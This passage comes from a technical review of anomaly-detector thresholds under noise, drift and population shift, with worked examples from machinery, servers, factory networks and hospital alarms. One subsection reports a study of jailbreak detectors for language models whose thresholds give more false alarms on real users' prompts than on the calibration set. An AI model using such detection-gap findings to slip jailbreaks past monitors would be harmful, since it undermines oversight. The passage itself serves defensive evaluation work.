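The AUROC across several machines can fall when some machines' scores shift more than others, even if the ranking on each machine is intact. Suppose that anomalies on two machines score on average three standard deviations above normal inputs, which gives each machine an AUROC of 0.98. A perturbation then raises all of one machine's scores by three standard deviations, so its normal inputs score about the same as the other machine's anomalies. The AUROC for the two machines together falls to 0.87. A separate threshold for each machine would fix this, although the drop looks like a ranking failure.

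Jensen and colleagues found this pattern in three sets of machine data. Their detector reconstructs the readings of one type of sensor from those of the others, and they tested it under loads and speeds left out of training.

| Machine | Conditions left out of training | AUROC within each condition | AUROC for all conditions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating machine | None | 0.96–1.00 | 0.99 |
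| Rotating machine | Two of three loads | 0.97–1.00 | 0.87 |
| Brushless motor | Five of 14 speeds | 0.86–1.00 | 0.68 |
| Induction motor with one broken rotor bar | Three of five loads | 0.605–1.00 | 0.87 |

On the rotating machine, leaving out two loads hardly changed the AUROC within each load but lowered the combined AUROC from 0.99 to 0.87, because healthy readings had different scores under different loads. Jensen and colleagues concluded that unseen conditions mainly shift the scores and leave healthy and faulty readings well separated.

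The brushless motor results support this conclusion. At the five unseen speeds, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.96, well within the range for the nine familiar speeds. If each speed contributed equally, only one in 14 of the comparisons behind the combined AUROC of 0.68 would pair a healthy reading with a faulty one at the same speed. The other pairs would need an average AUROC of about 0.66 to produce that combined value.

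The induction motor is a partial exception. At full load, which was missing from training, the AUROC was 0.605, so a damaged reading scored higher than a healthy one only about 60% of the time. Even the threshold that Jensen and colleagues adapted to each load caught only 58% of the damaged readings there. Training on every load raised that AUROC to just 0.73, which suggests that one broken bar is hard to detect at full load even when training includes it.

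The induction-motor data consist of 25 experiments, covering five states of health at five loads, so there is apparently only one recording for each combination. The AUROC for a given load may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the healthy and faulty recordings, such as the temperature of the motor. Repeated recordings would show how much this matters.

### Park and Min's comparison of thresholds

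Park and Min compared fixed and re-estimated thresholds. They trained six detectors on clean data from three servers in SMD and never retrained them. Their main models were AnomalyTransformer and TranAD, both based on transformers, and USAD, an autoencoder with two competing decoders. For comparison, they included a recurrent autoencoder, a convolutional network called TimesNet and a simple moving-average method, EWMA-Residual.

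Park and Min altered the test inputs in seven ways: random noise, spikes, missing blocks, frozen readings, scaling drift, several faults added together, and a sequence with a different fault in each part. They also tested the detectors on data from other systems: two NASA spacecraft datasets, SMAP and MSL, and the SWaT water-treatment dataset. Because the models expected 38 measurements, Park and Min filled the missing SMAP channels with zeros and dropped the surplus channels from MSL and SWaT. An input that carried a server measurement in training could therefore carry a spacecraft reading in the test, which is a much bigger change than noise.

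They set the clean-fixed threshold using clean validation data, re-estimated an "adaptive" threshold for each test condition, and derived an "unsupervised adaptive" threshold from the test scores alone, for example as a percentile.

Park and Min conclude that the clean-fixed threshold catches anomalies but has poor precision, which would describe a flood. However, they also report that its F1 was often close to zero on SMAP and MSL, and a flood cannot produce such a low F1 when anomalies are that common. With a share $\pi$ of anomalous inputs, a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$,

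$$F_1=\frac{2\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f+\pi}.$$

Even if the detector flags every normal input ($f=1$), this gives

$$t\le\frac{F_1}{\pi(2-F_1)}.$$

In SMAP, 12.83% of the data are anomalous, so an F1 of 0.02 means the detector caught at most 8% of the anomalies. A detector that flagged everything would catch them all and have an F1 of 0.23. The near-zero F1 scores are evidence that the detector missed anomalies, probably because the threshold from the server data was too high for the anomaly scores on spacecraft data.

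The next table compares the F1 from flagging everything with the main models' published results on unaltered data. (The shares count single readings rather than windows, so the true F1 from flagging everything may be somewhat higher.)

| Dataset | Share of anomalies | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of the three main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | 4.16% | 0.08 | 0.23–0.25 |
| MSL | 10.48% | 0.19 | 0.36–0.44 (both spacecraft sets) |
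| SMAP | 12.83% | 0.23 | 0.36–0.44 (both spacecraft sets) |
| SWaT | 12.14% | 0.22 | below 0.12 |

Even without noise, the models did worse on SWaT than flagging everything would, so their further losses under noise are weak evidence about their robustness to it. On SMAP, the unsupervised threshold raised F1 to between 0.19 and 0.23 for the three main models. This is no better than flagging everything, although Park and Min count it as a recovery.

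The threshold comparison is more informative on clean server data, where AnomalyTransformer and TranAD had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.92. On the same inputs, AnomalyTransformer's F1 was 0.16 with the clean-fixed threshold and 0.33 with the unsupervised one, so the clean-fixed threshold was clearly misplaced even without noise. F1 doesn't show whether it was too high or too low. An F1 of 0.16 on SMD could come from a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 41% of normal inputs, or from one that catches 11% and flags 1%.

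Park and Min's main result is a 60% to 70% drop in F1 on noisy server data, with losses of 68.6% for AnomalyTransformer and 72.0% for USAD. A fixed threshold may not explain the drop, because they describe the adaptive threshold as their standard setting. If they re-estimated the threshold for each kind of noise and F1 still fell this far, either the noise damaged the ranking of anomaly scores or the re-estimation worked badly. Poor re-estimation is plausible, because AnomalyTransformer's F1 on clean server data was only 0.11 with the adaptive threshold, lower than with the fixed one.

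It is also unclear whether the main results came from the adaptive threshold. AnomalyTransformer's F1 scores under the three thresholds were 0.16, 0.11 and 0.33, all outside the range of 0.23 to 0.25 in the main results for the same kind of data.

The losses also do not fit the results for individual faults. USAD's F1 stayed at about 0.21 or higher under the strongest random noise, scaling drift and spikes. Its clean F1 was at most 0.25, so it lost no more than 16%. Even if missing blocks and frozen readings had reduced its F1 to zero, the average loss over the five single faults would be about 50%, not 72%. The 60% to 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about any particular threshold.

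Under strong random noise and scaling drift, every main model's AUROC stayed above 0.85, so the models still largely ranked anomalies above normal windows. Strong spikes lowered the AUROC of both transformer models to about 0.55. At that level, a threshold that caught 90% of anomalies would also flag 87% of normal windows if the scores were Gaussian with equal spread. USAD kept an AUROC of 0.80 under the same spikes, so the type of fault alone does not determine whether a model loses detection ability or only has a misplaced threshold.

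The study's comparison reports F1, AUROC and a version of F1 that counts whole anomalous intervals. To show how a threshold fixed on clean data performs under each fault, it would need to report the true and false positive rates at that threshold.

### Conflicting evidence from cloud monitoring

In *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, Islam and Miranskyy (2026) attribute many poor results to the threshold. They calibrated five detectors on training data only and tested them on four datasets. In one dataset of repeated computing jobs, some applications' normal test readings drifted steadily away from the training data. Reconstruction errors rose even outside the labelled anomalies, and the detectors scored strongly negative on a benchmark that penalises false alarms. For IBM's production data, Islam and Miranskyy likewise attribute many near-zero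 and negative scores to unstable calibration rather than a failure to detect anomalies.

Dhyani and Mukherjea's results on the same IBM data suggest a ranking failure. They tested several versions of a recurrent autoencoder and counted every five-minute reading separately. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Version | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only after repeated high scores | 0.18% | 0.23% |
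| All changes combined | 0.26% | 0.57% |
| Original | 0.98% | 1.1% |
| Scores rescaled by their median and typical deviation | 13% | 14% |

The versions differ greatly in how many readings they flag, but none flags anomalous readings at much more than twice the rate it flags normal ones. In the last row, 3.6% of the flagged readings are anomalous, compared with 3.3% of all readings. Lowering the threshold would apparently have added alarms almost at random.

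One objection is that the labels cover whole incidents, in which many readings may look ordinary, and operators need only one alarm per incident. But counting one alarm as enough favors detectors that raise alarms often. The rescaled version more than doubled its score on the benchmark, which rewards early detection within an incident. The 873 anomalous readings come from 18 incidents, or about 48 readings each, so independent random alarms on 13% of readings would flag an incident of that length more than 99% of the time.

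Both explanations may be right for the detectors each team tested. Calculating the AUROC separately for each week of data would help decide between them. A high AUROC within each week but a low one overall would mean the scores had drifted, while low weekly figures would mean the ranking was poor throughout.

### Finding the cause of a live flood

During a live flood of alerts, engineers have no labels, so they cannot calculate an AUROC. They can still narrow down the cause with five checks if they keep the raw inputs and the scores.

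Engineers can plot a histogram of recent scores over one of the calibration scores. If the whole histogram has moved but kept its shape, the same shift has probably affected all inputs. A second peak suggests that a fault affects only some inputs, and a wider histogram suggests noise that varies between inputs. Because almost all live inputs are normal, the histogram shows how normal scores have moved but not whether anomalies still score higher.

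The size of the change is more useful than the test result alone. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures it as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Shifting Gaussian scores by half a standard deviation produces a gap of 0.20. With one score from each of 3,500 independent servers and a much larger calibration set, chance alone rarely produces a gap above 0.023.

Drift tests can raise false alarms when samples are small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several statistical tests over 30 days with no real change. The population stability index, a common way to compare histograms, raised alarms nearly every day when batches had fewer than 200 samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave the best balance of false alarms and sensitivity at a batch size of 200.

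Engineers can count alarms by machine and by measurement. Alarms concentrated on a few machines suggest local faults. If alarms rise on every machine, engineers can break the reconstruction error down by measurement. The same 25 sensors reading zero on every machine would suggest that a data-collection program has failed. Engineers also need to check the raw readings, because reconstruction error can spread from faulty measurements to healthy ones.

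**Inspecting a random sample of alarms** can confirm the flood but doesn't reveal its type. The sample should cover the whole flood, because the most recent alarms may all come from one event. In the data centre with a 35% false positive rate, only one alarm in 390 is real, so a sample of 100 would probably contain no real anomalies. One analyst checking 12 an hour would need just over eight hours. Finding no real anomaly would put precision below about 3% with 95% confidence, which is enough to confirm the flood.

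A second sample, taken from the highest scores, can help show whether the detector still ranks anomalies above normal inputs. Suppose the data centre's detector normally catches 90% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate, and its scores for normal and anomalous inputs are Gaussian with equal spread. If a perturbation raises every score by the same amount, more than half of the day's 1,100 highest scores will still belong to real anomalies, compared with only about two of the 1,100 if the AUROC has fallen to 0.55. A sample of 20 would usually be enough to tell these cases apart. Engineers should first set aside machines with obviously broken sensors, because those machines could account for most of the highest scores.

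Running stored clean readings through the live system tests whether the detector itself has changed. If their scores are the same as before, the cause lies in the new inputs. If their scores have risen, someone may have changed the preprocessing or loaded the wrong model. Engineers should replay the raw readings, since replaying already preprocessed ones wouldn't reveal a preprocessing fault.

**Scoring known anomalies under the same perturbation** is the most direct check of whether the detector still ranks anomalies above clean inputs. Engineers take stored clean inputs and confirmed anomalies from past incidents, alter both in the way they believe the live inputs have changed, and score them. The scores of the altered clean inputs should reproduce the live score histogram. If they don't, the simulated change is wrong or incomplete.

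Engineers then find the threshold that gives the nominal false positive rate on the altered clean inputs and count how many altered anomalies exceed it. If the share is close to the original true positive rate, the extra false alarms are mainly due to a misplaced threshold. If it is much lower, recalibration will reduce false alarms, but the detector will still miss many anomalies it used to catch. Few organisations have many confirmed anomalies, so the estimate will be rough. With 27 of 30 caught, the 95% Wilson interval for the true positive rate runs from 74% to 97%. Future anomalies may also differ from the past ones used in the test.

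### When a widespread real fault looks like a perturbation

Suppose a cooling unit fails and the air entering all 3,500 servers warms by 8 degrees. The whole score histogram shifts, alarms increase on every server, and each sampled alarm shows the same slightly high temperature. Stored clean inputs still score normally, and known anomalies may still score higher than the live readings. Temperature sensors that all read 8 degrees too high could produce the same results.

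The checks cannot reliably separate these cases because they compare the new inputs with the old ones, not with the actual room temperature. A separate thermometer can tell them apart, just as an independent instrument can for the misreading power meter described earlier. Fan speeds and power draw may also help. If a software error adds 8 degrees only to the recorded temperatures, both should stay the same, whereas real heat would probably make the fans run faster. Fan speeds are less informative when the sensor itself is wrong, since the faulty reading may control the fans.

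Timing is weaker evidence. A flood of alerts that starts minutes after a software update probably comes from the update, but the update may have caused a real fault, for example by switching off some of the cooling. Reversing the update and watching the scores doesn't distinguish a real fault from false alarms, because either would disappear.

Engineers should therefore find the cause before they recalibrate. If the cooling has failed, recent readings come from overheating servers, and a threshold based on them will classify overheating as normal. Automatic adjustment carries the same risk. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that a threshold that adjusts itself to hold the false alarm rate steady also adapts to slow changes, whatever their cause. While looking for the cause, the team can group the alarms into a single incident, with one person investigating the shared rise in temperature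 and the others looking for servers that stand out from the rest.

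## Choosing a fixed threshold that allows for perturbation

Engineers who expect certain perturbations can allow for them before deploying a detector. They can calibrate one threshold on a mixture of clean and altered inputs, set a separate threshold for each known condition, add a margin for the worst case, or require several high scores before raising an alarm.

Suppose a known sensor fault in the data centre raises the scores of 5% of the servers by two standard deviations, and that normal and anomalous scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The threshold fixed on clean data has a nominal false positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of anomalies.

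| Threshold | Standard deviations above the clean mean | False positive rate, healthy sensors | False positive rate, faulty sensors | False positive rate, all servers | Anomalies caught, healthy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-fixed | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 2.8% | 90% |
| Calibrated on the mixture | 2.95 | 0.16% | 17% | 1.0% | 74% |
| High enough for the faulty sensors | 4.33 | below 0.001% | 1% | 0.05% | 24% |
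| Separate for each group | 2.33 and 4.33 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 90% |

Separate thresholds do best because they take into account which servers have the fault. Without that information, a higher threshold removes false alarms but also misses more anomalies.

### Calibrating on a mixture of conditions

Engineers calibrate on a mixture by altering some of the held-out normal inputs in the ways and proportions they expect, scoring all the inputs, altered or not, and applying one of the ordinary clean-data rules to the pooled scores. Each input should enter the pool once, under one randomly chosen condition, because altered copies of the same input are not independent examples. If future inputs arrive in the same mixture, their scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores and the usual guarantee holds.

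The guarantee covers only the average over the mixture. If a condition makes up a share $w$ of the inputs and the overall rate is $\alpha$, the condition's own false positive rate can be as high as $\alpha/w$. For a fault on 5% of servers and a nominal rate of 1%, that limit is 20%, and the rate in the table is 17%. The guarantee also holds only if the proportions stay the same. If the fault spread to 30% of the servers, the overall rate would rise to 5.2%. If the fault never occurred, the detector would miss 26% of anomalies instead of 10%, with little benefit in return.

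Yun and colleagues tested what happens when the pool leaves out a condition. Across 12 combinations of image dataset and classifier, they set each threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 5,000 harmlessly altered images. They then measured how many other harmless images and how many attacks it flagged.

| Calibration images | False positives on crops | On flips | On noise | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
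| Crops only | 5.0% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Flips only | 23.7% | 5.0% | 23.3% | 97.8% |
| Noise only | 65.6% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| All three pooled | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 88.4% |

Calibrating on one alteration controlled false alarms only for that alteration. Calibrating on the pool controlled them for all three, but the resulting threshold missed 11.6% of attacks, about five times as many as the threshold calibrated on flips alone. Part of that difference is a tradeoff for fewer false alarms, since the flips-only threshold flagged nearly a quarter of the cropped and noisy images.

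Moving a threshold probably can't explain the whole table. For any one model with a fixed score, if calibrating on noise causes many false alarms on crops, then crops score higher than noise, and calibrating on crops should flag very few noisy images. It flagged 22.3% of them. The likely reason is that Yun and colleagues also refitted the scale of the score to each pool, and that their score treats unusually low measurements as suspicious as well as high ones. One of the score's two measurements also compares each image with its unaltered original, which a detector in use would not have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a calibration pool must cover the expected conditions, but the 88.4% doesn't predict how a working detector would perform.

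Engineers also have to choose alterations that resemble the real ones, because even blur and pixelation had very different effects in the earlier corruption test.

### Calibrating on the wrong population

A calibration set can also fail because its prompts come from different people than the prompts the detector is used on. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, prompts written to get a language model to ignore its safety training. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. They then tested five detectors on four language models with harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users.

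The false positive rate exceeded the 5% target in 19 of the 20 combinations, ranging from 6.8% to 30.4%, and was 2.6% in the other. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly produce a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 combinations were above that. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, the rate again exceeded the target in 19 of 20 combinations.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the rates close to 5% but usually reduced detection. The table gives four examples, with detection averaged over twelve kinds of attack.

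| Detector | Language model | False positives, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95% | 71% |
| GradSafe | Mistral | 30.4% | 75% | 35% |
| Windowed perplexity | Vicuna | 17.4% | 23% | 12% |
| HiddenDetect | Mistral | 2.6% | 4% | 9% |

The last row is the combination that had been below 5%. Its threshold was too high for real users' prompts, so recalibration lowered it and caught slightly more attacks.

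This is a change of population, because real users write differently from the people who composed the Dolly prompts. Nobody altered the prompts themselves, so the study gives no estimate of how noise or a fault would affect these detectors. It does rule out a small calibration set as the explanation for one detector, MTK, which had fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on an equally small set of ToxicChat prompts. MTK and the linear probe had also used other Dolly prompts as reference or training data, and the Dolly calibration prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts. This resembles the bias from calibrating on training data, even though no prompt appeared in both sets. Thresholds set on either collection of real users' prompts worked better on the other collection than the Dolly thresholds did, though not perfectly.

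### A separate threshold for each known condition

If a separate signal shows which condition applies, engineers can calibrate a threshold for each condition in advance and switch between them. Each threshold stays fixed, and the choice between them does not depend on recent scores.

In *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic*, Ha, Beuster and colleagues (2026) applied this to a factory test network in September 2026. OPC UA is a standard that industrial machines use to communicate, here over a private 5G network. Encryption hides the contents of the messages, so the detectors judge each five-second window by features such as message size, timing and direction. When a device restarts its modem or loses its connection, its traffic changes in ways that can look like an attack. The network's signalling messages record most of these events, so the researchers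 used a second, higher threshold from the start of signalling until 35 seconds after it ended, joining events that were close together. The higher threshold applied to 27% of the test windows.

On a stable network, four classifiers trained on both normal traffic and attacks had false positive rates between 4.6% and 5.0%. Harmless connection events raised the overall rates to between 5.1% and 7.6%. Most of the extra false positives occurred in the periods around the events' signalling.

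Ha and colleagues chose the second threshold to give the fewest false alarms without losing more than a set share of attack detections on validation data. They tried limits from 0 to 5 percentage points. The false positive rates inside and outside the connection periods were closest to equal with a limit of 2 points.

| Classifier | False positives outside connection periods | Inside, one threshold | Inside, second threshold | All windows, before and after | Fall in true positive rate, percentage points |
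|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.0% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 7.3% → 6.1% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | 4.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 5.1% → 4.5% | 2.3 |
| Support vector machine | 5.4% | 13.4% | 6.4% | 7.6% → 5.7% | 3.2 |
| XGBoost | 5.4% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 6.7% → 5.4% | 2.6 |

For the support vector machine, the second threshold reduced false alarms from about 55 to 41 an hour. The strictest limit, which allowed no loss on the validation data, had almost no effect, and three of the four classifiers kept their original thresholds. The loosest limit cut false alarms by 27% to 38% but lowered the true positive rate, which started between 72% and 81%, by 5.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

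All four classifiers lost more than the 2 points allowed when tested on new data, because the limit applied only to the validation set. The losses are also concentrated in the connection periods, since only windows inside them can lose detections. If those periods cover 27% of the attack time as well, the support vector machine's true positive rate fell by about 12 points within them. An attack during a reconnection is therefore much more likely to be missed than the overall figure suggests.

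The test favoured the method by always having the attack and the reconnection affect different devices. If one device both reconnected and came under attack, the two changes in its traffic would mix, which could raise or lower the scores. Ha and colleagues also didn't compare their method with raising the single threshold until it gave the same overall false positive rate, so it is unclear how much the signalling information contributed.

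With separate thresholds, the minimum of 99 or 299 normal examples for a 1% rate applies to each condition. Separate thresholds also need a reliable way to identify the condition. In the data centre, a server with an unrecorded fault has a false positive rate of 37%, and a healthy server wrongly listed as faulty has only 24% of its anomalies caught. The signal that identifies the condition should come from something other than the anomaly score or the readings behind it. Otherwise, a real failure could look like a known sensor fault and be judged against the higher threshold.

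Hospitals face the same choice when setting alarm limits for individual patients. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* found that 10% of patients caused more than half of all low blood oxygen alarms, whatever the alarm setting, which suggests that personal limits would help. But some of those patients may be the sickest, so loosening their limits could remove alarms for the people a missed alarm could harm most.

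### Worst-case margins

Sometimes engineers know roughly how widely the scores vary but not the shape of their distribution. If normal scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the false positive rate of a threshold $k$ standard deviations above the mean:

$$P(S\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

The proof takes any positive number $u$ and considers the average of $(S-\mu+u)^2$, which is $\sigma^2+u^2$. Every score at or above the threshold contributes at least $(k\sigma+u)^2$ to this average, so the share of such scores is at most

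$$\frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(k\sigma+u)^2}.$$

This ratio is smallest when $u=\sigma/k$, where it equals $1/(1+k^2)$. Setting the bound equal to the nominal rate $\alpha$ gives

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

To guarantee a 1% rate, the threshold must therefore be $\sqrt{99}\approx 9.95$ standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for Gaussian scores. If engineers also know that the distribution has a single peak, a sharper version of the inequality multiplies the bound by 4/9.

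| Nominal rate | Gaussian scores | Any distribution with a single peak | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.81 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 6.59 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 21.1 | 31.6 |

Nobody can improve the last column without more information, because some distributions reach the bound. If 1% of scores lie 9.95 standard deviations above the mean and the other 99% lie 0.1 below it, the mean and standard deviation are exactly as assumed. Real scores rarely look like this. A threshold at 9.95 would protect against the possibility, but it would miss practically all anomalies in the data centre, which score on average 3.6 standard deviations above the clean mean.

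Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, applied a similar bound to machinery under computer control. Their detector predicts the readings of $p$ sensors and combines the prediction errors $r$ into one score,

$$z=r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors in normal operation. The score is never negative and averages $p$, so the share of normal scores above a threshold $\tau$ is at most $p/\tau$. Setting $\tau=p/\alpha$ keeps the false positive rate within $\alpha$ for every error distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. With two sensors and a 5% rate, the threshold is 40, compared with 6.0 for Gaussian errors.

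They simulated both thresholds 100,000 times with each of two kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise, the Gaussian threshold gave false alarms 5% of the time, as intended, and the robust threshold gave none. With heavy-tailed noise, the false-alarm rate was 29.81% for the Gaussian threshold and 0.83% for the robust one.

Heavy tails alone probably don't account for the 29.81%. The noise followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and errors with that distribution and the stated covariance would exceed the Gaussian threshold only about 6% of the time. The simulated noise therefore probably had a larger variance than the detector assumed, although the paper describes the covariance as unchanged. In that case the guarantee did not apply, and the robust threshold held because its margin was very wide.

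The guarantee fails whenever a perturbation moves the mean or variance outside the assumed set. If noise triples the variance of every error, $z$ averages $3p$, and the threshold meant to guarantee 5% guarantees only 15%. A constant sensor bias also raises the average of $z$. For a general anomaly score, engineers can widen the set to include shifts of up to $D$ clean standard deviations and spreads of up to $R$ times the original. The threshold must then be

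$$k=D+R\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

standard deviations above the clean mean. A shift of 1 and a spread of 1.5 put the threshold for a 1% rate at 15.9.

When a score averages many measurements, added noise can push normal inputs over even a very high threshold. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent residuals, noise that adds 50% to their variance raises the mean score by 11.2 clean standard deviations. A threshold set 9.95 clean standard deviations above the clean mean would flag about 79% of normal inputs with this noise.

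A wide margin also lets larger faults and attacks go undetected. With the robust threshold of 40, an error can grow 2.6 times as large as with the Gaussian threshold before it sets off an alarm. Renganathan and colleagues calculated how far an attacker could push the system without setting off an alarm, and found that this range grows steeply as the permitted false alarm rate falls.

A margin based on a known limit misses fewer anomalies. If a perturbation can raise a score by at most a fixed amount, adding that amount to the clean threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below its clean value. The data centre's threshold of 4.33 is an example, but it still catches only 24% of anomalies on servers with healthy sensors.

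### Requiring several high scores

A persistence rule raises an alarm only when high scores last or recur. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines (2025)* describes a simple version for detecting slugs, which are plugs of liquid that disturb the flow of oil. A counter goes up by one after each positive detection and returns to zero after a negative one, and the alarm sounds when it reaches $\kappa$. With readings every five minutes and a minimum duration of 15 minutes, $\kappa$ is 3, so the alarm sounds at least ten minutes after the first high score.

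If normal scores exceed the threshold independently with probability $f$, the chance that any given $\kappa$ scores in a row all exceed it is $f^\kappa$. When $f$ is 1%, requiring two high scores in a row reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. A shift of two standard deviations raises $f$ to 37%, and two in a row then still occur 14% of the time and three in a row 5%. Requiring consecutive high scores therefore helps much less when false alarms are frequent than when they are occasional.

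Requiring several consecutive readings above the threshold also misses short anomalies. If each reading during an anomaly has an independent 90% chance of exceeding the threshold, a rule that requires three in a row catches 95% of anomalies that last six readings, 73% of those that last three, and none that last two.

Scores on normal data are seldom independent. A frozen sensor or a constant offset can keep the score high for hours, so the persistence rule only delays the false alarm. Overlapping windows have the same effect, since one spike enters 50 consecutive windows of length 50. Engineers can require more than 50 high scores in a row or count only windows that share no readings. On a server that reports every five minutes, either choice adds about four hours to the delay.

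*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes (2018)* confirms that prediction errors in a control system are correlated from one step to the next even without an attack, so false alarm rates calculated by assuming independence are consistently wrong. The paper instead simulates the system for a long time at many thresholds, records the false alarm rate at each, and picks the threshold that gives the desired rate. Engineers without a simulator can run the complete alarm rule on long recordings of normal operation that include the perturbations they expect.

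Bhatnagar and colleagues' Merlion library includes a looser rule by default. Their example requires two high scores within an hour and then suppresses further alarms for two hours. They report that such rules often raise precision greatly without lowering the true positive rate, and that production systems commonly use them. The benefit of requiring two scores again depends on the false positive rate. With a reading every five minutes and independent scores, a high score on normal data has an 11% chance of following another within an hour when the rate is 1%, but a 99.6% chance when it is 37%. If 175 of the data centre's servers had a rate of 37%, suppression would still reduce their false alarms from about 18,600 to 1,900 a day, but the five analysts can check only 480.

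When most alarms are brief, as on hospital monitors, a short delay can prevent many of them. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to estimate how often different settings would trigger an alarm for low blood oxygen. With a limit of 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut the estimate by 44%, from 4.8 to 2.7 alarms per patient per day. Lowering the limit to 83% while keeping the 20-second delay cut it to 1.9.

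The risk of these settings is harder to measure. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated that an extra ten-second delay could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms, 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms and 11% of low-blood-pressure alarms. The recordings don't show which patients would have recovered on their own and which would have got worse, so the paper treats the figures as upper limits and leaves open whether the changes are safe.

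Adding up evidence can work better than requiring an unbroken run. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) keeps a running total,

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+s_t-b),$$

where $s_t$ is the latest score and $b$ is an allowance slightly above the normal average. An alarm sounds when $g_t$ passes a limit $h$. Several moderately high scores can therefore trigger it even if none would do so alone.

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS (2026)* used a running total to recognise unknown ships from small peculiarities in their radio transmissions. In trials of 50 transmissions, with both methods set to a 5% false alarm rate, the running total caught 85.3% of unknown ships, compared with 65.9% for a detector that judged each transmission separately. It was slower, taking a median of 17.4 transmissions to raise an alarm, compared with 10.8 for the other detector. Raising the limit on the total lowered the false alarm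 rate to 1.0%, but 37% of unknown ships then went undetected within the 50 transmissions.

The same accumulation makes a cumulative sum vulnerable to small, lasting perturbations. Suppose the allowance is half a standard deviation above the normal mean and the limit is five standard deviations. If a fault raises every score by one standard deviation, the total climbs by half a standard deviation per reading on average and passes the limit after about ten readings. The cumulative sum would eventually raise an alarm on every affected machine, whereas a single-score threshold with a nominal rate of 1% would flag only 9.2% of the same readings.

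## Using a threshold that adapts during operation

An adaptive threshold is recalculated from recent scores, so it can rise when a perturbation raises the scores of normal inputs and fall again when the perturbation ends. Because recent scores have no labels, every update rule depends on an assumption about them, usually that most come from normal inputs or that real anomalies are brief. When the assumption is wrong, the threshold adapts to a real fault and the alarms stop.

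### Rolling percentiles and running averages

A rolling percentile applies the clean-data percentile rule to the last $W$ scores:

$$\tau_t=Q_{1-\alpha}(s_{t-W},\dots,s_{t-1}),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the empirical percentile. The detector compares the new score $s_t$ with this threshold, adds it to the window and drops the oldest score. The rule assumes that anomalies make up much less than a share $\alpha$ of the window. In the long run it flags about that share of inputs whatever their condition, which means some alarms on a perfectly healthy machine and too few on a badly broken one.

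When the threshold is the 99th percentile of the last 1,000 scores, ten of those scores lie above it. If a server's fan fails and every score after the failure is higher than every score before it, the first 11 faulty readings set off alarms. The 11 highest scores in the window then all come from the fault, and the lowest of them becomes the threshold. If the fault produces a constant score, the alarms then stop, which happens after 55 minutes on a server that reports every five minutes. If the scores vary, alarms become less frequent. After $k$ faulty readings, the next one has a chance of $11/(k+1)$ of setting off an alarm, which is 11% after 100 readings and 1.1% after 1,000.

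The threshold also stays high after the repair. If the fault lasted a day, or 288 readings, its scores continue to set the threshold for another 990 readings, about three and a half days. A new anomaly during that time goes unnoticed unless it scores about as high as the old fault.

A threshold set from the pooled scores of many machines does not adapt to a fault on just one. In the data centre, one faulty server contributes one score in 3,500, too few to move a 99th percentile, so its alarms continue. A fault on more than 35 servers, or 1%, can still raise the threshold for every server. Pooling also does not stop the false alarms caused by a harmless sensor error on a single server.

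A running mean and deviation need less memory, because the detector stores only two numbers. With an update speed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mu_t=(1-\lambda)\mu_{t-1}+\lambda s_t,\qquad v_t=(1-\lambda)v_{t-1}+\lambda(s_t-\mu_{t-1})^2,$$

and the next threshold is $\mu_t+k\sqrt{v_t}$. At $\lambda=0.1$, a score loses half its influence after about seven readings. The rule assumes that recent scores are normal and that their mean and deviation describe the upper tail well enough.

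With this rule, the threshold can rise above a large fault's scores even faster than with a rolling percentile, because the variance depends on the squared distance from the mean. If normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, and a fault scores 10, then one faulty reading raises the mean to 1 and the variance to 10.9. The threshold rises from 3 to 10.9, which is above the fault's score.

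### Moving the threshold after each alarm

An online conformal update uses only the detector's own alarms. If $A_t$ is 1 when reading $t$ sets off an alarm and 0 otherwise, a rule with a step of 0.1 and a target of 1% is

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+0.1\,(A_t-0.01).$$

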